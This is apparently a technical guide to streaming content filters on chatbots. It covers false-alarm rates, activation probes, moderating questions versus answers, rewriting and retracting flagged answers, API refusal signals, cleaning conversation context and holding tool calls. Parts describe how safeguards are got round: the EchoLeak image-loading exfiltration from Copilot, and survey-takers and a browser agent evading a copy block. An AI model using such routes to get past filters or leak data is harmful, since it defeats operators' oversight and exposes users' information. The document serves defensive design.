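StreamGuard missed about 40 of the 813 answers and Qwen3Guard-Stream missed about 64, with almost the same number of false alarms. Training on the highest rating stopped harm even earlier but increased false alarms by half.

The "on time" measure is lenient about capture, because a detector counts as on time even if it stops at the last word of the harmful sentence, when the client may have received almost all of it. The harmful sentence was also the first one in 91% of the test answers, so the test provides little evidence about answers that turn harmful halfway through.

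StreamGuard and the other detectors in the comparison took between 2.4 and 9.5 milliseconds per decision. A model writing 80 tokens a second takes 12.5 milliseconds per token, so a server could hold each token until the detector had checked it without the reader noticing. At that speed, false alarms limit how often a server can check more than delay does.

### How false alarms add up

Suppose a filter wrongly flags harmless text once in 1,000 checks, and a single flag ends the answer. A harmless answer has to pass every check, so the chance that the filter stops it is 1 − 0.999^*n* for *n* checks. For an 800-token answer checked in buffers of 50 tokens, *n* is 16 and the chance is 1.6%. If the filter checks every token, *n* is 800 and the chance is 55%.

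| False alarms per check | One check at the end | 16 checks (800 tokens, buffers of 50) | 60 checks (3,000 tokens, buffers of 50) | 800 checks (800 tokens, every token) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 15% | 45% | Almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.6% | 5.8% | 55% |
| 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.16% | 0.6% | 7.7% |

To stop no more than one harmless 800-token answer in 200, a company can allow about one false alarm in 3,200 checks if it checks every buffer, or about one in 160,000 if it checks every token.

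The calculation assumes that checks are independent, but in practice they aren't. If a filter misclassifies a medical question, it may misclassify most of the answer too, so false alarms cluster and fewer answers are affected than the table suggests. False alarms do still accumulate in practice. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) describes ResponseGuard, a fast filter that the researchers ran after every sentence. It interrupted 95.0% of harmful answers, typically only 7% of the way through, but also 28.5% of harmless ones. In 16-sentence answers, a false-alarm rate of about 2% per sentence would be enough to cause that. The researchers chose a setting that favoured stopping early, and a less sensitive one would interrupt fewer harmless answers but miss more harmful ones.

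If one answer in 10,000 is harmful, as assumed earlier, a detector that stops 28.5% of harmless answers would stop about 2,850 of them for every harmful answer. The Streaming Content Monitor, which stops 2.3% of harmless answers, would stop about 230.

Requiring more evidence before stopping an answer reduces wrongful stops. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a rule that flags an answer only when two tokens in a row look unsafe, and Kavumba and colleagues adopted it. If the detector wrongly flagged 0.1% of tokens, with independent errors, the rule would reduce the chance of wrongly stopping an 800-token answer from 55% to about 0.08%. The real gain is smaller because detectors tend to misjudge neighbouring tokens together. Cunningham and colleagues average the detector's scores over 16 tokens during training, so that one odd word can't get an answer flagged.

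The Streaming Content Monitor's rule counts flags over the whole answer, so it wrongly stops long answers more often than short ones. Suppose the detector wrongly flags one token in 1,000 at random and stops at the third flag. It would stop about 5% of harmless 800-token answers and 58% of harmless 3,000-token answers, while the two-in-a-row rule would stop only 0.3% of the long ones. The harmless answers in FineHarm average just 216 words, about 290 tokens, so the reported 2.3% probably understates the false alarm rate for a chatbot that writes long answers. A company using this rule should count flags over only the last few hundred tokens.

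Another way to reduce false alarms is to check less often. Yu and colleagues chose to check whole sentences because single tokens carry only fragments of meaning and make a filter's decisions unstable. They also trained their filter on the unfinished beginnings of harmless answers so that it wouldn't treat incomplete text as suspicious in itself. None of this solves the basic problem, which *FreoStream* (2026) attributes to the missing text. A filter that can't see the rest of an answer tends to block sensitive but harmless content and is worse at resisting deliberate attempts to evade it.

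### The detectors AI companies use on their own models

A company that runs its own model can check the model's activations as well as its text. Activations are long lists of numbers that the model computes at every step as it writes. A probe is a very small classifier trained to spot signs of harm in them. Because the model has already computed the activations, a probe needs almost no extra computing. *Kelp* (2025) describes a research detector of this kind, which runs alongside the model as it writes.

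Anthropic uses a probe as the first stage of a two-stage system. The probe checks every conversation and sends suspicious ones to a larger classifier, which evaluates the question and answer together. The system then combines the two scores, giving the probe's slightly more weight. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* explains that this design reduces wrongful refusals because a false alarm in the first stage only triggers a second check. Anthropic can therefore make the probe oversensitive without annoying users.

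Cunningham and colleagues tested the system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a month from 1 December 2025. The probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic, and the full system flagged 0.05%, or roughly one in 110 of the escalated cases. Anthropic's first version, in 2025, had raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points. The new design's improvement is probably smaller than the gap between 0.38 and 0.05 suggests, because the researchers' rebuilt version of the earlier system had a refusal rate of only 0.073%.

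An average false-alarm rate also doesn't show which users are wrongly flagged most often. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that Anthropic's first version wrongly flagged 1.5% of questions from one chemistry test and 26% from a harder one. Larger classifiers made fewer such mistakes. The newer probe, used alone, also flagged more harmless scientific requests than the larger classifiers. A company should therefore measure false alarms separately for the users most likely to trigger them, such as chemists for a weapons filter or nurses for a self-harm filter.

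According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), classifiers that read the activations of the two larger GPT-5.6 models can pause the stream when harmful content seems likely. A separate check then decides whether the content really is harmful, and the system either blocks the rest of the answer or resumes the stream. A false alarm delays the answer briefly instead of ending it, so the first classifier can act early. The pause helps only if the classifier reacts before the harmful words reach the user.

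OpenAI's monitoring caught 89.7% of high-risk answers about biology and 79.8% of those about cybersecurity in a deliberately difficult set of examples. OpenAI doesn't report how often the monitoring wrongly flags harmless answers, but it acknowledges that the safeguards can get in the way of legitimate users and lets them retry on a less capable model.

The second check can be slow because few answers need it. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* compares ResponseGuard, which took 68 milliseconds per verdict, with a filter that wrote out its reasoning first and took about 10 seconds. A model writing 80 tokens a second could finish an 800-token answer in that time, so a reasoning filter is too slow to check an answer as it streams, but it can judge the occasional paused answer. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a similar arrangement, in which a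 larger classifier handles only the cases whose probe scores fall between two thresholds. The developer controls how much compute this takes by moving the thresholds.

Companies that rent a model through an API usually can't read its activations, so they have to rely on a text-based detector such as StreamGuard or Yu and colleagues' filter. Text-based detectors also keep working when the model changes, whereas OpenAI has to train its activation classifiers separately for each model.

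### Checking the question, the answer or both

If a filter blocks a question, there is no answer to retract, but a harmless question can still produce a harmful answer. An employee who asks for a summary of last week's emails may get a colleague's medical details, and a filter that checks only the question would not catch this.

Detectors are trained on few harmful answers to harmless questions. Only 160 of the 12,837 harmful answers in FineHarm are of this kind, and Kavumba and colleagues report that their training data had none. A company mainly worried about leaked secrets or stories that turn explicit should test a detector on its own examples before relying on published scores.

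*Choosing Where and How to Moderate* (Hu, Park and colleagues, July 2026), by researchers at Microsoft and the interpretability company Goodfire, compared the options by what the user ended up with. Usefulness is the share of all questions that ended with a harmless, relevant answer on the screen, and Harmful Exposure is the share that ended with a harmful one.

In the main test, annotators wrote 1,250 prompts about sexual content, hate, violence and self-harm, at different levels of severity. GPT-4 or GPT-5.1 answered them, Microsoft's own filter checked the answers, and people labelled the results. A second test used 5,654 prompts from ToxicChat, a public dataset. GPT-5 answered these, a different filter checked the answers, and language models did the grading.

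| What the filter checks | Usefulness, main test | Harmful Exposure, main test | Usefulness, ToxicChat | Harmful Exposure, ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94.00% | 3.68% | 95.79% | 1.33% |
| Question only | 47.84% | 1.28% | 84.31% | 0.28% |
| Answer only | 85.68% | 2.40% | 92.55% | 0.62% |
| Question and answer | 45.84% | 0.96% | 83.20% | 0.19% |
| Answer, with rewriting | 95.04% | 2.40% | 95.99% | 0.62% |

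Used alone, checking the question prevented more harm than checking the answer, but it blocked far more conversations. In the main test, checking the question blocked 622 conversations and prevented 30 harmful answers, or about 21 blocks for each. Checking the answer blocked 120 conversations and prevented 16, or between seven and eight blocks for each. The models already handled most harmful questions safely, so blocking those questions mostly removed acceptable answers.

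Even the better ratio is poor. Of the 120 answers the filter blocked, 104 were harmless, and it let through 30 of the 46 harmful ones. Only 26 of the 120 were replies to harmless questions, so many of the wrongly blocked answers were probably careful replies to harmful questions. A filter can easily block a refusal because it names the harmful subject.

Hu and colleagues recommend setting a ceiling on Harmful Exposure and then picking the most useful option below it. Based on the main test's results, a company that could accept 2.4% would check only answers, one that could accept 1.28% would check only questions, and one that needed 0.96% would check both. None of the three setups got below 0.96%. The test used deliberately difficult prompts, so these percentages don't predict what a company would see on its own service.

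The researchers replayed 150,454 inputs from a live product and labeled them automatically because privacy rules kept people from reading them. Checking both questions and answers blocked about 224 inputs, while checking only answers blocked about 172. By the automatic labels, dropping the question check let through about two more harmful answers, which may still be too many where even one more could be disastrous.

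The Harmful Exposure measure counts what the user is left with, so a streamed answer that appeared for ten seconds and then vanished would count as blocked. The study's figures for checking answers assume that the server holds the whole answer until the filter has finished. A company that streams answers should count every answer in which the client received harmful text, using the marker test's distinction between delivered and displayed text.

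The check also has to come first when an agent can send emails or make purchases, because a filter that reads the answer afterwards can't undo those actions.

### Rewriting the answer instead of blocking it

In the last row of the table, the server has a small model write a safe version of each flagged answer, then runs the same filter on the new version. If it passes, the server sends it. Otherwise, the server blocks the answer without trying again. In the main test, the server replaced 117 of the 120 flagged answers with rewritten ones and blocked the other three. People judged all 117 to be harmless and relevant, and Usefulness rose above the level with no filter.

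Rewriting didn't reduce Harmful Exposure, because the 30 harmful answers that the filter missed never reached the rewriting model. Rewriting repairs the damage from false alarms, but only a better filter can catch more harmful answers.

A good refusal also counts as useful. Hu and colleagues reviewed 109 rewritten answers and found that 72 were refusals, which averaged 61 words, down from 326 in the originals. The other 37 still addressed the harmless part of the request and averaged 248 words, down from 382. Someone who lost a short story to a false alarm might not consider a polite refusal an adequate replacement.

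The server has to rewrite an answer before sending any of the original. If it has already streamed the original, the client holds both versions, and comparing them shows exactly which passages the filter flagged. A plain retraction would reveal less. Rewriting therefore suits a design that holds back the whole answer until it has been checked. A server that has already released several approved buffers can rewrite only what follows, and the new text has to fit a beginning written for a different ending.

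Rewriting a flagged answer can add little delay. In the main test, the fastest set-up took an average of 0.47 seconds to choose a rewriting prompt and produce the new text. Together with a 0.4-second check, this would lengthen the wait for an 800-token answer from 10.4 to about 11.3 seconds, and only for flagged answers. A set-up that used a large language model to classify each request before rewriting took almost 14 seconds for the same step, so the choice of model affects the delay more than the decision to rewrite.

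In some answers related to self-harm, the rewriting model removed crisis-line details from the original. The filter passed these versions because it checks for harmful text and doesn't check whether anything is missing. For answers on this subject, the server should add the crisis-line details after the rewritten answer passes the filter, so that they don't depend on what either model writes.

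## What to do when the filter objects after text has gone out

Even a good detector sometimes flags text after the client has received it, including when the company checks each buffer before sending it. Late flags are routine in the asynchronous modes, which send text before checking it. The company can't delete what the device has stored, but it can stop the text spreading further and find out what leaked.

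1. The server ends the stream and stops the model, so that the company doesn't pay to generate the rest.
2. The server sends a reason code, a fixed value that tells the client a filter stopped the answer.
3. The client removes the partial answer from the page and from its own memory.
4. The server deletes the partial answer from the stored conversation, which the model reads before it writes its next answer.
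5. The server records what it delivered. It should write this record while it sends the text, because step 4 deletes the ordinary copy.
6. The client tells the user that a filter stopped the answer.

A user's interruption of an answer must not cancel the check on the text already sent.

### How Anthropic signals a refusal

According to Anthropic's current documentation, *Refusals and fallback*, classifiers on recent Claude models, including Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5, can decline a request before the model has written anything or partway through an answer. In both cases the application receives a successful response, with status 200 and "stop_reason" set to "refusal". Anthropic tells developers to treat any partial output as incomplete and discard it.

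The response can also name the policy area, such as "cyber" or "bio", and give a short explanation. Both fields are empty when the refusal fits no named category, and the explanation's wording can change, so the application should act on the stop reason and use the explanation only for display.

In a stream, the stop reason comes late. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* explains that the opening message leaves it blank and that only a "message_delta" event, near the end, supplies it. Until then the client can't tell a refused answer from any other. An application that checks only for errors won't notice the refusal even then. In simplified form, it works like this:

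```
try:
    for piece in stream:
        show(piece)
    save(answer)
except ApiError:
    clear(answer)
```

Anthropic reserves errors for failed requests, which carry status numbers in the 400s and 500s. A refused answer opens with status 200 and ends in the normal way, so the last line never runs. The partial text stays on the page. The application also saves it as a finished answer and sends it back to the model with the next question. The repair is to replace the line that saves the answer:

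```
    if stop_reason == "refusal":
        clear(answer)
    else:
        save(answer)
```

Developers are safer still if they save an answer only when its stop reason is one they have listed as acceptable. Anthropic's sample code handles refusals separately but returns the text for any stop reason it doesn't list, so it would display a blocked answer if Anthropic introduced another stop reason for blocked answers. Developers who use Managed Agents, Anthropic's hosted service for agents, need a further check, because a refused turn there can report "end_turn", the value for a normal finish. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* tells them to look for "refusal" in the accompanying details as well.

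Monitoring that counts errors also misses refusals. A refused request in a batch job even comes back marked "succeeded". Anthropic recommends logging every refusal as a separate event.

The reason code also has to distinguish a refusal from a technical fault. Anthropic warns that an error can occur in a stream after the server has reported success. When a server error interrupts Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, Anthropic says the program keeps what the model completed, runs any finished tool calls and carries on. That is sensible after a technical fault but not after a refusal, because the partial text is then the problem. A client that receives no stop reason, perhaps because the connection dropped, should treat the answer as unfinished and check the answer's status with the server before saving anything.

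A gateway can make it hard for an application to tell that an answer was blocked. When Cisco's DefenseClaw blocks an answer partway through, it sends a block message in the model provider's usual format, followed by the normal end-of-stream marker. The application gets no error status, so its developers have to find out how to recognise the block message.

When a classifier stops an answer mid-stream, Anthropic charges normal rates for the input and the output already streamed, even though the application must discard that output. Microsoft's *Content streaming* describes a similar rule for Azure OpenAI, which applies even in the default mode, where the filter checks text before the service sends it. To disrupt large-scale attempts to get round its safeguards, Anthropic also charges for some refusals that arrive before any output, in three categories where it measures few false alarms. Sending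 a refused request to the same model again usually produces another refusal, so automatic retries can add charges without producing an answer.

### When a second model continues the answer

Anthropic's rule about discarding partial output has an exception for server-side fallback, a beta feature that lets a developer have another Claude model take over a refused request. If the first model refuses mid-stream, the API keeps its partial text, marks where it stopped, and has the second model continue from there. Without streaming, the response omits the partial text, and the second model answers without seeing it.

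Continuing the text is better for a user whose harmless answer set off a false alarm, because none of the answer disappears. But it assumes that the text the client received before the stop was acceptable, which is a less safe assumption when the classifier reacts late. For content in the "nothing unchecked" rows of the earlier table, the developer should discard the partial answer and send the original request to a different model, or avoid streaming.

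Even with a fallback model, a refusal can reach the user, because the API returns it if the fallback model is too busy. Anthropic therefore suggests counting refusals separately from answers served by a fallback model, and raising an alert when the gap between the two counts grows.

### Cleaning the stored conversation

A language model has no separate memory of a chat. For each new answer, the application sends it the conversation so far, called the context. If the application removes withdrawn text from the page but leaves it in the context, the model can still quote or paraphrase it.

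The leftover text also interferes with the rest of the conversation. Anthropic says developers must reset the context after a refusal, or further refusals will follow. Developers can remove or rephrase the turn that caused the refusal, or clear the whole history. Anthropic's sample code clears everything, which is simple, but a user an hour into a long piece of work loses all the earlier context. A gentler approach is to remove the last question and its partial answer, and to clear more only if the next request also fails.

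By default, some software may remove the user's question from the history but keep the answer that the filter rejected. Strands Agents' *Guardrails* describes a toolkit for building agents that can use Amazon Bedrock's filters. When a filter intervenes, the toolkit automatically overwrites the user's message in the history so that it doesn't cause later questions to be blocked. It can also overwrite the model's output, but the developer has to turn that on.

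The order of the checks can matter too. Pydantic, which makes a toolkit with similar checks, warns that cleaned text reaches the history only if every check in the chain finishes. If one check removes a secret from the user's prompt and a later check blocks the request, the original prompt stays in the history. Putting the cleaning step last avoids this, but then the earlier checks receive the secret.

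The clean-up should also cover conversation titles and suggested follow-up questions, which a marker test can check.

### What happens when withdrawn text stays in the context

In *Nothing to See Here* (September 2026), Zhang, Jiang and Zhang measured how often withdrawn information comes back. They give the example of a user who asks a model to remove a password from some code before sharing it. The model deletes the password, then adds a comment saying that it has done so and quoting the password in full. They call a statement like this a revision trace.

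Zhang and colleagues gave six models 100 writing tasks in which a user asked for an item and later withdrew it. The finished text, or deliverable, was for a third person who had not seen the conversation. In the conversation tests, 56.9% of deliverables contained a revision trace, and an automated reader that saw only the deliverable could recover the withdrawn item from 13.7% of them. In a second set of tests, the models worked as agents with the same material in files.

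The table gives those results and the effect of several defences.

| Defence | Traces, conversation | Item recovered, conversation | Traces, agent | Item recovered, agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.9% | 13.7% | 50.3% | 13.4% |
| Better of two defensive system prompts | 32.9% | 2.7% | 40.1% | 10.1% |
| Output-side filter that deletes sentences about the edit | 10.2% | 1.3% | 19.7% | 3.1% |
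| Sending only the body of the reply, without surrounding remarks | 5.5% | 0.6% | 18.0% | 2.9% |

Most of the leak came from the trace sentences. The reader recovered the item from 303 of 1,239 deliverables. After the researchers deleted the trace sentence, it recovered the item from only 24. When they deleted an unrelated sentence of similar length instead, it still recovered the item from 293.

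In matched tests, the reader recovered the item from 14.7% of deliverables when the user had asked for it and then withdrawn the request. When the user had only ever asked the model to leave the item out, the reader recovered it from between 4% and 6% of deliverables, depending on when the instruction came.

The study tested withdrawal by users, not by filters, so it offers limited evidence about filter retractions. When a filter retracts an answer, the user has often read some of it already and learns little if the model repeats it later. The risk is greater when other people read the model's later output, such as a summary that an employee forwards or a file that an agent saves and colleagues open.

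Zhang and colleagues also did not test deleting the item from the context. Deletion should work because a model can't quote a passage that the application doesn't send it. The model can still write something similar if the question that prompted the passage remains, so it makes sense to remove or rephrase the question as well.

Instructions are a weak substitute for deletion. Telling four of the models that their entire reply would go to the recipient reduced traces from 59.8% to 36.4%. The output-side filter did much better, but it had a list of names for each withdrawn item and notes on which content to keep. A company that has just retracted an answer knows exactly which text it withdrew and could have its filter look for that text, though paraphrases would be harder to catch.

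### Recording what was delivered and telling the user

The record should contain the text the client received, the time, the filter's decision, and any actions the chatbot took. Without this record, the company can't tell the owner of a leaked password to change it. Because the record contains text the company wanted to withhold, few people should have access to it, and it should have a deletion date.

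In Microsoft's asynchronous mode, each filter result includes a "check_offset", the character position up to which the filter has finished checking. Subtracting this from the position of the last character sent gives the amount of unchecked text on the user's device. Positions count from the start of the prompt, so the application has to include the prompt's length when calculating the position of the last character sent.

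Microsoft recommends the mode only to developers whose applications can remove text already on display. Its filter results also mark the stretch of text they cover, so a client could delete that stretch and keep what came before. If a long story had one mildly offending line, the user would lose much less than if the whole story were deleted. Keeping the earlier part of dangerous instructions would be a mistake, because it may contain the useful steps.

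Anthropic advises developers to write their own refusal messages. The message should say that a filter stopped the answer, rather than blame the connection, as Qwen's notice did. It shouldn't promise that the text is gone, since the company can't know that. Keeping the user's question where they can edit it and offering a way to report a mistake also helps.

If the withdrawn text contained confidential information, the message to the reader should give only a general reason, so that it doesn't confirm what they saw. The company should record the details and share them directly with the person whose information leaked.

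### Effects that no retraction undoes

Many chatbots can also act by writing a tool call, a structured request for another program to do something such as send an email or cancel an order. Once the other program has acted, deleting the call from the conversation doesn't undo the action.

OpenAI's *Guardrails* explains that, in the company's toolkit for building agents, a check on the user's input starts at the same time as the model by default. The model may therefore already have run tools when the check objects. Developers can make the check finish first, which adds some delay. Checks on the output apply to the agent's final answer, and the tools have normally run by then.

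The remedy is to hold each tool call until a check on that call has passed. OpenAI's toolkit lets developers attach a check to an individual tool, and the check can reject a call before the tool runs. These checks cover tools that the developer writes as functions, but not hosted tools or the built-in ones for operating a computer, running commands or editing files, which need separate protection. At the gateway, DefenseClaw's blocking mode holds back the pieces of a streamed tool call until it has inspected the whole call.

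For the most serious actions, OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* recommends pausing for a person's approval. The toolkit stops before running the tool and can save its state, so the agent can resume where it left off even if the reviewer answers later. For security work, OpenAI also advises recording each decision and its outcome, and refusing the action if the review times out.

Holding every tool call would slow an agent down. A reasonable compromise is to immediately run calls that only look something up in the company's own systems, and to hold those that send, pay, publish or delete. An agent already waits for its tools, so an extra 0.4 seconds before it sends an email will rarely bother anyone.

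In Anthropic's fallback, a second model that takes over a streamed answer receives only the text that the first model wrote, not its tool calls. Developers must also remove from the history any calls from before the handover that the client was meant to run. If the client had already sent an email because of one of those calls, the second model would have no record of it and might send the email again. A client should therefore wait for the stop reason before it runs any tool calls, and then ignore those from before the handover.

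Tools that run on Anthropic's servers, such as web search, can finish before a refusal arrives. Anthropic noted in its June 2026 documentation that it returned the refusal in such cases instead of passing the request to another model. The developer's record should list the completed tool work, because the refusal doesn't cancel it.

Displaying an answer can also have effects outside the chat. If an answer contains an image stored on another site, the client may request the image from that site as soon as its address arrives. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that a web address can carry private information, which the site's owner can then read in its logs. The user may never notice, and removing the image a moment later doesn't recall the request. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) examines a case in which Microsoft 365 Copilot's chat window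 loaded an image automatically and could have passed company data to an outsider without a click. Microsoft fixed the flaw before it became public.

The client should not load images or other material from an answer until the filter has approved the answer, and should limit what it loads even then. A content security policy, which a website sends with its pages, can set these limits by listing the sites the browser may load material from. Reddy and Gujral include a strict policy among their remedies.

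A list of trusted sites isn't enough by itself. OpenAI points out that many legitimate sites forward visitors to other addresses, and that frequent warnings teach people to click through them. It therefore checks the exact address instead of the site. ChatGPT loads an address automatically only if it already appears in an independent index of the public web, built without access to anyone's conversations. An address indexed before the conversation is unlikely to contain that user's secrets. For other addresses, ChatGPT looks for a different source or asks the user first. OpenAI says ChatGPT sometimes shows the user the information that would be sent. This protects only against leaks through the address, and the page itself can still be misleading or harmful.

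### Why blocking copying on the device is weak

A company might try to make capture harder by disabling copying on the page. This takes a few lines of script, but like retraction, it depends on a device the user controls. It also doesn't change the browser's network record.

Xu and Malkin (2026) tested such a block in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, a study of people who use chatbots to fill in paid surveys. Their page disabled copying and pasting for 51 participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and recorded keystrokes. Seven of the 51 responses (13.7%) contained no keystroke data, while every response in the study's other groups contained some. Xu and Malkin suggest that these seven participants had altered or disabled the page's script, which would have removed the block too.

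Xu and Malkin estimate that at least 27.5% of participants may have used a chatbot even though copying was blocked. Without the block, their usual method flagged 83.7% of a similar group. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because that method relies heavily on copying and pasting and so couldn't be used on the blocked group. The block probably did deter some people, but 29.4% of the responses were of little use, such as a bare "yes" to an open question, and they recommend leaving copying enabled.

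The evidence is indirect, because missing keystrokes don't prove tampering and the participants wanted to finish a paid task rather than keep a withdrawn answer. Still, some of them apparently got round the block for only a small payment, and a person who badly wants a forbidden answer has at least as much reason to try.

Xu and Malkin also ran AI agents that operate a web browser through the same survey, 30 times with the block and 30 without. Perplexity's agent completed the survey 21 times without the block and never with it, because it pasted its answers. Claude's agent completed it 17 times without the block and 18 times with it, because it entered text another way, so the block stops only people and programs that rely on pasting.

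Screenshots are even harder to prevent. Xu and Malkin note that a participant could photograph the survey page and give the photo to a chatbot, which a copy block wouldn't stop. Some schools require students to take exams in a locked-down browser that shuts out other programs. The operator of a public chatbot can hardly require that of visitors, and even a locked-down browser can't stop someone from photographing the screen with a phone.

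A copy block would inconvenience people who regularly copy chatbot answers into emails and documents. It would apply to every answer, even though the filter later withdraws only a few.
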